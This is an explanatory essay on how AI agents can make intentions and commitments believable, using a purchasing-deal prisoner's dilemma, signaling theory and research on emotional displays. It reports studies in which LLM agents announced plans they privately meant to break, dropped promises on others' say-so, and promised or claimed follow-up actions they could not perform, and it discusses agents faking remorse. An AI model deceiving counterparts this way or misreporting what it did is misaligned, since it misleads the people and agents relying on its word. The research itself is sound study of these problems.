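# How AI agents can make their intentions and commitments believable to others

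## Why one agent's stated intentions are hard for another to believe

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as ordering supplies, booking freight or negotiating prices. Most agents that researchers study today run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who can usually change or replace it. Agents of different principals increasingly deal with one another, and in many of these dealings one agent has to rely on what another says it will do. Economists, psychologists, computer scientists and cryptographers have all studied what could give an agent good reason to rely on such statements.

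People also have to judge whether others mean what they say, and they rely partly on emotional signals. A blush or a burst of anger is hard to fake, so it helps others predict what the person will do next. An AI agent can easily produce any wording, tone of voice or facial expression, so other agents need different grounds for believing it.

### A deal between two purchasing agents

Suppose two manufacturers buy the same part from the same factory, and both want an outside inspector to check its two production lines. Their purchasing agents, A and B, agree in a chat that each will pay for the inspection of one line. The inspector sends the findings to both firms, regardless of who has paid. Both payments are due at the end of the month, and neither agent can see the other's payment before making its own, so either could quietly fail to pay.

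Suppose each firm's position is worth 1 without any inspection. Each inspected line costs the firm that pays for it 3 and is worth 2 to each firm. If both pay, each ends with 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. If only A pays, A ends with 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, while B reads half a report for free and ends with 1 + 2 = 3. If neither pays, both stay at 1. The table lists A's payoff before B's.

| | B pays (cooperates) | B does not pay (defects) |
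|---|---|---|
| A pays (cooperates) | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A does not pay (defects) | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Either agent can also walk away before the deal starts, which leaves each firm with 1.

If agents can walk away from a deal, we can measure how much trust it requires. Suppose an agent believes the other will pay with probability p, and leaving is worth 1. If it intends to pay, it expects 2p from the deal, so it does better to leave unless p is at least one half. If it intends to defect, it expects 1 + 2p, which is never worse than leaving. Mistrust therefore gives only the agents that intend to pay a reason to leave.

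When agent A writes "I will pay", agent B may want to know what A intends at that moment, whether A will still follow through at the end of the month, and whether A can pay. An intention here is what an agent currently plans to do, whether or not anything binds it to the plan. Some announcements are already false when an agent makes them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents write a private plan before making a public announcement. Where the agents broke their word most often, over 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan.

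An agent can make a promise sincerely and still drop it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, put six models into a simulated office chat where an assistant promises a colleague to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Under a rule the researchers take from theories of promising, only that colleague, someone the colleague names, or someone authorised by the operator's policy may cancel the promise. With no policy in the instructions, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after another team member told it not to bother, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%, mostly without asking anyone. Some models dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. Llama-3.1-8B did this in 64% of runs, partly because one of the tasks left out a text that the agent then had to ask for, and gpt-6-luna did it in 36%. When the instructions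 included a paragraph of policy on who may cancel, the two larger models checked with the right person instead. Nothing in these chats rewarded the agents for cheating, so insincerity does not explain the failures. In the inspection deal, someone at firm A who writes "leave that invoice" might likewise cause an agent to drop a promise made to firm B.

An agent may also be unable to do what it says it will do. A chatbot that answers "I will remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for promises of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. They sent 293 requests for some kind of follow-up to several models. Four small models with freely available weights, running without tools or any information about their own runtime, promised something impossible or claimed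 to have already done it in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable commercial model, did so in 4.4%, though this figure deserves some caution because the same model also graded the answers. The problem seems to shrink as models improve but does not vanish, since every model also made promises for which it had the right tool and then never called it.

Tang and colleagues also count promises on behalf of third parties, because an agent cannot directly commit another agent. "Our finance department will transfer the money on the 30th" is empty if agent A cannot instruct the finance department. Ability is easier to check than intention because it depends on A's tools and permissions at the moment of speaking. If firm A is willing to show a list of those permissions, B can read it without having to work out A's motives.

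### Cheap talk, signals and commitments

A signal is an observable act or feature from which others infer something they cannot see, such as an intention. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the everyday examples of a framed degree in a doctor's office and a phone message from an old friend. The phone message is close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, bind no one and do not change the payoffs. Research on LLM agents, such as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), uses the same definition.

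Cheap talk can be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer with a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. If Sally is happiest in whichever job suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can take her word. But if the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will say her ability is high in either case, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

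Both situations occur in the inspection deal. If A and B only had to settle who pays for which line, talk would do, since neither gains by misleading the other about that. "I will pay" is different. Suppose that agent A is one of two types. A payer does what it says, whatever the payoffs. An opportunist does whatever is best for its firm. B cannot tell them apart and puts the chance that A is a payer at q. If B believes A, it enters the deal and pays; if not, it walks away. Being believed then brings a payer 2 instead of 1, and it brings an opportunist 3 instead of 1. Both types want B to believe them, so both write "I will pay". By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is a payer, given that A has sent the message, is

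q × 1 / (q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1) = q.

A's message does not change B's belief about A. If q was below one half, B still declines, and a payer can't write anything that would change B's mind, because an opportunist would write the same thing.

Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a pooling equilibrium, all types of sender send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, which tells the receiver the sender's type. The argument assumes rather ruthless players. Farrell and Rabin concede in a footnote that real people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests. Experiments are needed to find out how closely LLM agents resemble these ruthless players.

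A costly signal would separate a payer from an opportunist, because a dishonest sender would lose more than it gained by sending it. The classic example is the economist Michael Spence's model of education. Employers cannot see workers' ability, so they pay more to workers with more schooling, which they can see. As Sobel explains, this works only if schooling is easier for more able workers. Otherwise, less able workers would get the same degree and the same wage.

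Expense alone therefore doesn't make a signal believable. In the inspection deal, being believed is worth 1 to a payer and 2 to an opportunist. If a signal costs both types the same, as an expensive gift would, then whenever a payer finds it worth sending, so does an opportunist, who has more to gain. A costly signal can separate the two types only if it costs a payer less than 1 and an opportunist more than 2.

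A commitment is an arrangement that makes an agent carry out a stated action even if it would otherwise gain later by not doing so, and it need not reveal anything about the agent's character. Suppose A leaves a deposit of 1.5 with someone who keeps the money if A fails to pay. If B pays, not paying brings A 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from paying. If B does not pay, not paying brings A 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, less than the 0 from paying. A does better by paying in both cases, so even an opportunist would pay. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rival states, makes the same distinction between conveying information about one's intentions and changing the choices one will face.

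A's deposit alone does not make the deal work, because B still gets 3 by keeping its money. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) observes that the players of a prisoner's dilemma already know all the payoffs, so more communication or understanding does not help them. A conditional commitment does help. If A can bind itself to pay if and only if B pays, B gets 2 by paying and 1 by keeping its money, so B pays too.

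All this assumes that B believes in the arrangement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the agent will follow through. A skilled swindler's false promises would meet that definition, so it is more useful to call a promise, threat or commitment credible when others have good reason to expect the agent to carry it out.

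### What is different about AI agents

Much of the above would also apply to two human buyers, but they would have a few cues that A and B lack. Most obviously, insincerity takes a person some effort, because they have to control their face and voice. An LLM agent can write "you have my word" with the same ease whatever it is about to do. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adds that an abundance of low-effort output also weakens signals that take more effort to produce. An AI system may back its words with something more substantial, such as a program, but output that only looks competent can dilute that signal.

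A human buyer also has one body and usually one name, whereas software is easy to duplicate. Hammond and colleagues point out that a deployer can create and destroy agents remotely and at will, and can claim to run one kind of agent while running another. Firm A could let an agent cheat, delete it, and send the same program back under a new name.

The principal's power over the agent matters even more for promises, because firm A can rewrite its agent's instructions, retrain it or replace it with a different model between the chat and the end of the month. An employer can pressure or dismiss a human buyer, but cannot simply remove her intention to pay. With an AI agent, even new instructions may undo an intention. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested current models in a simulated economy and report that their cooperative dispositions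 are not very "sticky", since a different framing of the task or a different suggested role can change the models' behaviour dramatically.

In other respects, AI agents have an advantage over humans. In principle, others can inspect a buyer program's internal workings, or run a copy of it to see what it does when the invoice arrives, and neither is possible with a human buyer. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that game theorists have mostly had human players in mind, and examines what changes when one player can run another's source code in advance. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) says that AI agents could even be entirely transparent to each other. Programs can also make some promises that people cannot. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI system that commits to erasing private information, which people cannot do because they cannot forget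 at will.

Access to another agent's program helps B only if B can work out what the program will do, which may be difficult in practice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that an agent may use a source of randomness that the simulator cannot predict, so a trial run shows only one possible action, which may not be the one the agent takes. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that advanced AI systems will be legible to one another at all. If they are produced by large-scale training, as current ones are, they may be as opaque as brains and far more varied. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life, and Leskelä suggests that they could be better at honesty and credibility than AI systems trained independently of one another.

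### Whose promise it is

When a human buyer says "I will pay", it is fairly clear who has promised, even if she speaks for her firm. It is less clear when agent A says it. Perrault and Wilder argue that AI agents have no clear locus of identity, because developers can copy, branch and retrain them, and there may be no single future version of an agent that would count as the one who made the promise.

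One candidate is the model, meaning the trained network. Its developer may be running it for thousands of customers at once, possibly including firm B. The model has no assets and makes no payments. If it has proved honest in tests, B learns about a general tendency of all the agents built on it, but very little about this invoice.

Another is the running instance, the copy that took part in the chat. It wrote the sentence, but it may be gone when the conversation closes. The payment then falls to a different instance, which knows about the promise only if someone stored a note of it. Perrault and Wilder mention a further difficulty, which is that repeated dealings may do less to sustain cooperation among agents that don't care about the reputation of their future continuations.

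The remaining candidate is the principal, firm A, which has the money, will still exist at the end of the month and has something to lose. It matters most for the inspection deal because the payment depends on its money. But firm A did not write the sentence and may never have read it, and it can change the agent. Leskelä discusses an old idea from economics, that a principal can gain credibility by sending a delegate with different incentives. For example, a manager whose only task is to keep the company in a market will answer a competitor's threats differently from the owners. But B must then believe that the principal has fixed the delegate's incentives, so B now has to decide whether to trust the firm rather than the agent. Evidence about one candidate does not automatically apply to another. B could know exactly which program agent A is running and still not know whether firm A will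 put money in the account.

Proposals for giving B good reason to believe A fall into five groups. The first is that AI agents can use emotional displays of their own, and the second is that an agent's plain statements can be enough. The third is that reputation can replace the signal, and the fourth is that contracts and third parties can replace it. The fifth is that other agents should inspect an agent's program or receive cryptographic proof about it.

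## How emotional displays make human promises and threats believable

The idea that AI agents could use emotional displays comes from a theory about people, the commitment theory of emotions. According to this theory, guilt, anger and love can make people carry out promises and threats even when doing so no longer benefits them, and visible signs of these emotions let others know that they are likely to follow through.

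### Binding oneself with a feeling

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain by giving up options. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) illustrates this with a general who burns the bridges behind his army. The enemy sees that the army will not retreat, and may retreat instead. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Schelling's story of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to release his victim if she promises not to testify against him. But he knows that once she is free she will have no reason to keep her promise, so both would be better off if she could bind herself to it.

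Suppose that breaking a promise would make a kidnap victim so miserable that she would rather stay silent. If the kidnapper could see that, he could let her go. Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and the economist Robert Frank both proposed that emotions can make promises and threats believable in this way. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a purely self-interested person who could choose what to care about would want a conscience. He answered that having one can benefit that person. A blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but where people need to be trusted, "there can be great advantage in being known to be a blusher".

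Frank developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). According to Collins's (2012) summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt holds people back from cheating when a cool calculation favours it, and anger drives them to punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Frank claims that natural selection favoured such emotions because of their effect on other people, so someone can benefit from a temper without planning to or knowing what it is good for.

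### Why the feeling and the display are both necessary

In *Emotions*, Collins gives the example of a customer who threatens to complain if a company serves her badly. The company earns 1 from good service and 2 from bad service. After bad service, the customer ends with 1 if she lets the matter drop and −1 if she complains, so the company ignores the threat. If complaining also gives her a satisfaction worth 3, she ends with 2 by complaining instead of 1 by letting the matter drop, and the company does better to serve her well.

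Her temper deters the company only if the company knows about it. If the company thinks she is calm, it will serve her badly anyway, and she will go to the trouble of complaining without having prevented anything. By looking angry at the right moment, she would warn the company in time to avoid both the bad service and the complaint.

The same is true of promises. According to a post on iCog, a blog about cognitive science, cheating is not worthwhile if the gain from it is no greater than the combined material costs, reputational damage and emotional burden. Suppose the two buyers in the inspection deal are people, and neither a fine nor a reputation is at stake. Cheating then gains a buyer 1, whatever the other does. If buyer A's guilt would outweigh that gain, A will pay. But an opportunist would also say "I will pay", so A's guilt does not help A until B can see some sign of it. The sign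 must also be connected to guilt, because B would learn nothing from a blush about what A will do if people blushed at random.

### What a display is worth

The display need not be perfect. Suppose that 40% of people keep their promises, and that a sincere-looking display appears on the faces of 80% of these people when they promise, and on the faces of 20% of the others. If B ignores faces, paying is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to B, which is less than the 1 from walking away. If B sees the display, the chance that A is a promise-keeper becomes

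0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73.

Paying is now worth about 1.45, so B pays. Without the display, the chance is 0.08 / 0.56, or about 14%, and B leaves.

A conscience can be an advantage under these conditions. Being believed is still worth 1 to a promise-keeper and 2 to a cheat, but B believes promise-keepers 80% of the time and cheats only 20% of the time, so on average a promise-keeper gains 0.8 and a cheat 0.4. The advantage disappears if cheats can produce the display more than 40% of the time. B would still benefit from trusting the display until cheats could produce it about 53% of the time, so between 40% and 53%, people go on believing it even though cheats gain more from it than honest people do.

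### Why cheats do not simply copy the display

The theory therefore has to explain what keeps cheats from copying the display. Frank argues that the emotion produces both the behaviour and its outward sign, so someone who feels no guilt at the thought of cheating also lacks whatever makes guilt show. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* defends Frank on this point. Biologists use the term "green beard" for a visible feature by which altruists could recognise one another, and the standard objection is that a cheat could grow the beard without the altruism. The red-beard paper treats this objection as a question about evolutionary success, separate from Frank's causal claim that emotions govern both behaviour and visible markers.

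In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) point out that if an emotional display is merely harder for cheats to produce, a mutation that let them produce it as easily as honest people do would spread. They think an arms race is more plausible, in which cheats get better at faking and everyone else gets better at spotting fakes. That could leave a population with frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation.

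Frank also expects honest and dishonest people to coexist, but for a different reason. According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, *Passions Within Reason* argues that people scrutinize others more closely the more they lose by meeting cheats. In the inspection deal, for example, if 90% of people keep their promises, even someone who lacks the display has about a 69% chance of being honest, so B does best to trust everyone. Cheats then earn 3 and honest people earn 2. If the more successful type spreads, the share of cheats will grow. Once honest people make up less than 80%, B again has reason to walk away from anyone without the display, and honest people earn more than cheats. With these numbers, the mix would settle at around 80% honest people.

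### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016), which reports a later repeat of the experiment, describes the original design. Ninety-nine people talked in groups of three strangers for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. The payoffs were those of the inspection deal, in dollars, except that nobody could walk away. The players could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promises. Each then predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were right more often than expected by chance. Because the players knew about the game in advance, anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative, an incentive that is rare in research on first impressions.

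Sparks and colleagues ran three similar studies and reanalysed an experiment by Jeannette Brosig (2002). They combined the results with those of the original study and a study by Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues (2012), for a total of 702 people. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, where 1 means that people guessed at chance and 2 means that the odds of someone predicting cooperation were twice as high for partners who cooperated as for those who didn't.

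| Study | People | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10–20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |
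| All six studies combined | 702 | | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) |

The combined effect is small but probably real. The results vary more between studies than chance would explain, and the only study that found no effect had the largest groups. The researchers left out players who announced that they would defect. Partners always believed these announcements, so including those players would have made people seem better at predicting whether a partner would cooperate.

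Accuracy seems to depend on the setting. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes without telling them that a game would follow. When the students guessed how their partners had played towards them, 109 of 206 guesses were correct, compared with about 108 expected by chance. Most people seem to have assumed that others would do as they did, since 87% of the guesses matched the guesser's own choice. Other participants watched the conversations on video and did little better. Those who didn't know about the game while watching got 228 of 409 guesses right, compared with 210 expected by chance, and those who knew got 213 of 411 right, compared with 207. An earlier study had linked crossed arms, leaning back and touching one's hands or face to selfish play, but these cues did not predict how the students played.

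These null results count against the idea that a face reveals a generally honest or dishonest character. They are weaker evidence about promises, because nobody in the small-talk study had promised anything, so a future defector had no lie to feel guilty about while talking. Sparks and colleagues note that predictions seem less accurate when the game comes as a surprise or when people see only pictures or video. They also list several studies in which facial features or expressions predicted cooperation or honesty.

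Even when people accurately predict whether others will cooperate, emotional displays may not be the reason. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, argue that many players are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other player to, and that this alone makes their choices predictable. In their data, predictions were better than chance, but selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators, so evolution would have favoured them.

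The earlier example can produce the same pattern once either side may cheat. Suppose that promise-keepers deal only with people who show the display, while cheats deal with anyone. If 40% of people are promise-keepers, they average about 1.14 and the cheats about 1.16, because promise-keepers now also bear the losses from trusting the wrong person. They overtake the cheats only when they make up more than about 45% of the population. Better-than-chance prediction is therefore not enough to give promise-keepers an advantage over cheats. This matters by Frank's own standard. In his reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, Frank (2005) restates his rule that economists may add a taste such as conscience to their models only if it plausibly does not hamper people in competing for resources.

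### Involuntary signs or social moves

In a 2012 study by Reed and colleagues, players talked before a prisoner's dilemma while a camera recorded their faces. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return. The partners may have distrusted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to exploit someone likely to cooperate.

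The best evidence on threats comes from an online bargaining experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe. A proposer offered a split of one dollar, and a responder could accept it or destroy the whole dollar. Before the offer, the responder sent a written demand with a short video in which she looked angry or neutral. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference. People often reject offers below half anyway, so the threat behind that demand was already believable. The angry face seems to have made a doubtful threat more credible, since intimidation alone should have raised offers at both demand levels.

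Sad expressions similarly made claims of misfortune more believable. Participants in a sharing game gave about 17 fish, worth a cent each, to a partner who said she had lost her catch and looked sad, and about 11 if she looked neutral. When the experimenter confirmed the loss, her sad expression no longer increased what they gave.

However, trained actresses played both the responder and the unlucky partner. They produced anger and sadness on request, and viewers were more inclined to believe them. The experiments support the claim that people treat displays as evidence, but also suggest that some people can produce a convincing display without having the motive behind it.

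This fits a rival account of facial expressions, which the psychologist Alan Fridlund set out in *Human Facial Expression* (1994). He argued that they are moves in a social exchange rather than involuntary signs of an inner state. On this view a smile is an invitation to be friendly, a scowl is a warning to stay away and a sad face is a request for help, whatever the person feels. The smiling experiment lends this some support. Psychologists distinguish felt smiles, which also involve the muscle around the eye, from contrived ones, and both kinds predicted cooperation. If smiles were informative only because they reveal real feeling, only felt smiles should have predicted it.

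An emotional display used as a social move can still be informative, but something other than involuntariness must make it reliable. The prospect of meeting again may do this, because someone who smiles and then defects could be confronted about it later. Sparks and colleagues suspect that students who have just talked face to face never quite believe that a game is a one-off, even when the experimenter promises anonymity.

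The two accounts differ over expressions that harm the person who shows them. A smuggler gains nothing by looking frightened at the border, so visible fear there would be hard to explain as a deliberate move. Reed and DeScioli raise this possibility but do not test it in their experiments. Which account is right may also depend on the expression. Most people can smile on request, but few can start or stop a blush at will, which is perhaps why Frank chose the blush as his example.

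### How far this holds for humans

The worked example assumed a far more reliable display than people seem to have. Rates of 80% and 20% correspond to an odds ratio of 16, while the six prediction studies together found 2.19. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, 2.19 means that roughly 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors make a good impression. Put these rates into the same calculation, and the chance that someone who makes a good impression will keep a promise is

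0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.5.

Paying is then worth exactly 1 to B, the same as walking away. An impression this weak can change B's decision only if B already thought the chance was between about 40% and 60%. Human displays can therefore change a close decision about a stranger, at least after a conversation in which both sides know what is at stake. They are too unreliable to justify a deal that B otherwise has good reason to refuse, and it is unclear how much of this modest accuracy comes from signs that people cannot control.

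## The view that machines can use emotional displays too

If a blush or an angry face can make a person's promise or threat more believable, a developer might give an AI similar displays. An AI purchasing agent could express regret after missing a payment, or anger when the other firm hints at dropping out of a deal.

Díaz and Blatter argue in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions* that software's emotional displays can give people a reason to respond even if the software has no feelings. They imagine a robot programmed to frown and then attack whoever is nearest. Anyone who sees the frown should back away, whether or not the robot is angry. Conversely, a child who throws a tantrum over sweets is really angry, but this gives the parents no reason to hand over the sweets. The reason to respond comes from some feature that tends to accompany the display, such as a tendency to attack.

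This fits Frank's theory, in which guilt is useful to others because it changes what people do. A mechanism that stopped an agent from cheating would serve the same purpose if it also showed on the agent's face or in its words.

### How people respond to a machine's face

People do respond to artificial expressions. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) had 945 people in the United States and Japan play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for lottery tickets. They told some people that their partner was another participant and others that it was an autonomous machine, but the partner was always a computer script with a virtual face. The script defected in the first round and then copied the person's move from the previous round, a strategy known as tit-for-tat.

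Only the face differed. A cooperative face showed joy after both sides cooperated and regret after the script exploited the person. A competitive face showed regret after mutual cooperation, as if it had missed a chance to cheat, and joy after exploiting the person. A neutral face never changed. The faces also looked typically American or typically Japanese, so a partner could seem to come from the person's own culture or the other one. The table shows how often people cooperated, combining the results for supposed humans and supposed machines.

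| Partner's face | Partner from the other culture | Partner from the same culture |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 29% | 29% |
| Neutral | 39% | 37% |
| Cooperative | 45% | 46% |

The difference between cooperative and competitive faces is clear, but the advantage of a cooperative face over a neutral one is smaller and could be due to chance.

People often cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. In this experiment, the penalty appeared only when the partner seemed to come from the other culture. People then cooperated in 41% of rounds with supposed humans and 34% with supposed machines. But when such a partner had a cooperative face, cooperation did not differ significantly between supposed humans and supposed machines.

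A partner's actions affect cooperation more than its facial expressions do. In a later experiment, de Melo and Terada paired each of 321 people with one of two scripts (*The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, 2020). The generous script always cooperated if the person had just cooperated, and sometimes cooperated even if the person had just defected. The extortionate script defected often enough to do better than the person, but cooperated often enough that the person still did best by cooperating. People cooperated about 31 percentage points more with the generous script than with the extortionate one, and about 10 points more with a cooperative face than with a competitive one. The face had a significant effect only when the script was generous. All the participants believed they were playing against other people.

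De Melo and Terada suggest that expressions matter mainly when there is doubt about what someone will do, and that an extortioner's actions soon remove the doubt. People may also have disbelieved the extortioner, since they rated its expressions at 4.0 out of 7 for genuineness, compared with 4.9 for the generous script. Disbelief seems the better explanation, because the generous script's intentions were just as easy to read from its moves, yet its face still had an effect. But the evidence that the face's effect differed between the two scripts is not strong. The standard test fell just short of significance, and only a more targeted test was significant.

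These experiments also show that a machine can easily display emotions that don't predict its behaviour. In the 2019 experiment, every face was paired with the same tit-for-tat script, so people couldn't use the face to predict what the script would do next. They still cooperated about 16 points more with the cooperative face than with the competitive one. This did them little harm against tit-for-tat, and over 20 rounds they could learn from experience if a face was misleading. Agents A and B each make only one payment, so B would discover its mistake only after paying.

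Expressive faces may not be the best way to overcome the machine penalty. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) conclude from earlier research that emotional expressions and human-like faces alone have had little effect. They ran a prisoner's dilemma with 1,152 people, who met a new partner in each round and exchanged messages before choosing. The researchers told them truthfully whether each partner was a person or a machine. The machines were LLM agents with either a cooperative persona that tried to help the human, a selfish persona, or a fair persona that weighed both sides' interests but slightly favoured its own.

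People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with the cooperative agents, which always kept their promises, and least with the selfish ones. Fair agents occasionally broke their promises, and participants considered them less capable of feeling than humans. So neither perfect honesty nor an apparent capacity for emotion explains why people cooperated with them. The best predictor of cooperation was how much people expected other participants in the same situation to cooperate.

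The result for the cooperative agents suggests that no signal of good intentions can guarantee cooperation in return. Many participants seem to have exploited these agents, and B could likewise keep its money even if agent A's display were perfectly believable.

### Guilt in artificial agents

The experiments with faces concern how observers react. The commitment theory also requires an emotion that makes an agent behave differently, to its own disadvantage, and researchers have used simulations to study whether such an emotion could survive. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) simulates agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and copy the strategies of more successful agents. In each round, an agent can cooperate by giving up an amount c so that its partner gains a larger amount, b. If both cooperate, each gains b − c, and if both defect,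 each gets nothing.

Guilt in this model is a number that rises when an agent defects. A guilt-prone agent has to give up γ in payoff to lower it again. This loss represents the pain of guilt or making amends. The agent may then start to cooperate, or it may keep defecting and taking the loss. Some guilt-prone agents feel guilty whatever their partner is like. Others feel social guilt, which arises only if the partner also feels guilty about defecting. They have to give up an extra γₛ to find out whether the partner does.

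Consider agents with social guilt that defect in the first round and then cooperate if the partner feels guilty too. When two of them play ten rounds, each gets nothing in the first round, pays γ + γₛ, and then gains b − c in each of the other nine. When one of them meets a defector without guilt, it goes on defecting and merely pays γₛ in each of the ten rounds for checking. The guiltless defector gets nothing from anyone. If the two types are equally common in a large population, the guilt-prone agents do better when

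9(b − c) > γ + 11γₛ.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the left side is 9. Guilt that reduces payoff by 2 per offence is then worth having if checking reduces payoff by less than about 0.64 per round.

Guilt can also be too weak. If γ + γₛ is less than c, an agent loses less by feeling guilty than by cooperating, so agents that feel guilty and keep defecting do better than those that reform.

Agents that feel guilty regardless of the partner lose no payoff to checking the partner's feelings, but guiltless defectors exploit them. This kind of guilt died out when any agent could meet any other. Social guilt, which depends on the partner's feelings, survived if checking reduced payoffs only slightly, and did best when guilt reduced them by about as much as cooperating did. Guilt did better when agents dealt only with their neighbours, because guilt-prone agents then formed clusters and mostly met one another.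 On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, with b = 2 and checking that reduced payoffs little or not at all, social guilt dominated when guilt reduced payoffs by anything from about 1 to 8. In networks with a few highly connected agents, even guilt that ignores the partner's feelings became common when b was 4.

The simulations show that an agent can gain overall from an emotion that takes points off its score, provided that others have the emotion too and can recognise it. But none of the simulated agents can show guilt without losing those points. Suppose we add a faker that always defects and displays guilt without losing any points, and let γ = 2 and γₛ = 0. Two reformed agents earn 9 − 2 = 7 each over ten rounds. A faker paired with one of them earns 2 in each of the nine rounds after the first, or 18 in total, while its partner ends with −9 − 2 = −11. Checking for guilt no longer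 protects the guilt-prone agents, because the faker passes the check.

### What happens when anyone can produce the display

Like a person who can fake emotions, an LLM agent can send a remorseful message or show a worried face just as easily when it is about to cheat as when it is not. Human displays are valuable because they are harder for dishonest people to produce than for honest ones, and that difference is missing for the agent.

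In the earlier example, 40% of people kept their promises, and a sincere-looking display appeared on 80% of them and on 20% of the others. Now suppose that the others also produce it 80% of the time. If B sees the display, the chance that A will keep its promise is

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.4.

This is the same as before B saw anything, so paying is again worth only 0.8 to B, and B should walk away. The result could be even worse for honest agents, because opportunists gain more from being believed than promise-keepers do, and so have more reason to make sure they always look sincere. If opportunists always look sincere and promise-keepers do so 80% of the time, the chance that a sincere-looking agent will keep its promise falls to 0.32 / 0.92, or about 35%.

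*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) gives a more general account of why easy imitation has this effect. It defines a mental proof as an observable act that certifies something others cannot see about a person's mind, such as an intention or a skill. People need mental proofs when they cannot rely on reputation or punishment to keep one another honest.

An act can provide this proof by requiring a person to give something up. Each person has only one brain, so someone who spends an afternoon writing a letter can't use that time for anything else. The letter is a costly signal, with effort in place of money. An act can also provide proof if only someone with certain knowledge could perform it. For example, a student who solves unfamiliar problems shows that she understands the subject. Cryptographers study formal versions of such tests, in which someone who has the knowledge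 can always convince the examiner and someone who lacks it almost never can.

A sincere apology relies on both understanding and effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite Aaron Lazare, who says an effective apology identifies who offended whom, acknowledges in detail what happened, recognises the harm and affirms that the behaviour broke a norm. Suppose firm A missed an earlier payment to firm B, and A's human buyer writes to acknowledge that the delay held up B's production and that A broke their agreement. Her letter shows that she understands what B needs, and the effort she put into it suggests that she values the relationship enough not to break the agreement again. The apology fails if it gets the facts wrong or looks hastily written.

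An LLM agent with access to the correspondence could write an equally good letter in seconds, so the letter would no longer be evidence of effort. It would still show that the agent can work out how the delay affected B, but other capable agents can do that too, including one that is about to miss the next payment. If Firm A also paid compensation for the delay, B could treat the payment as evidence and would not need the expression of remorse.

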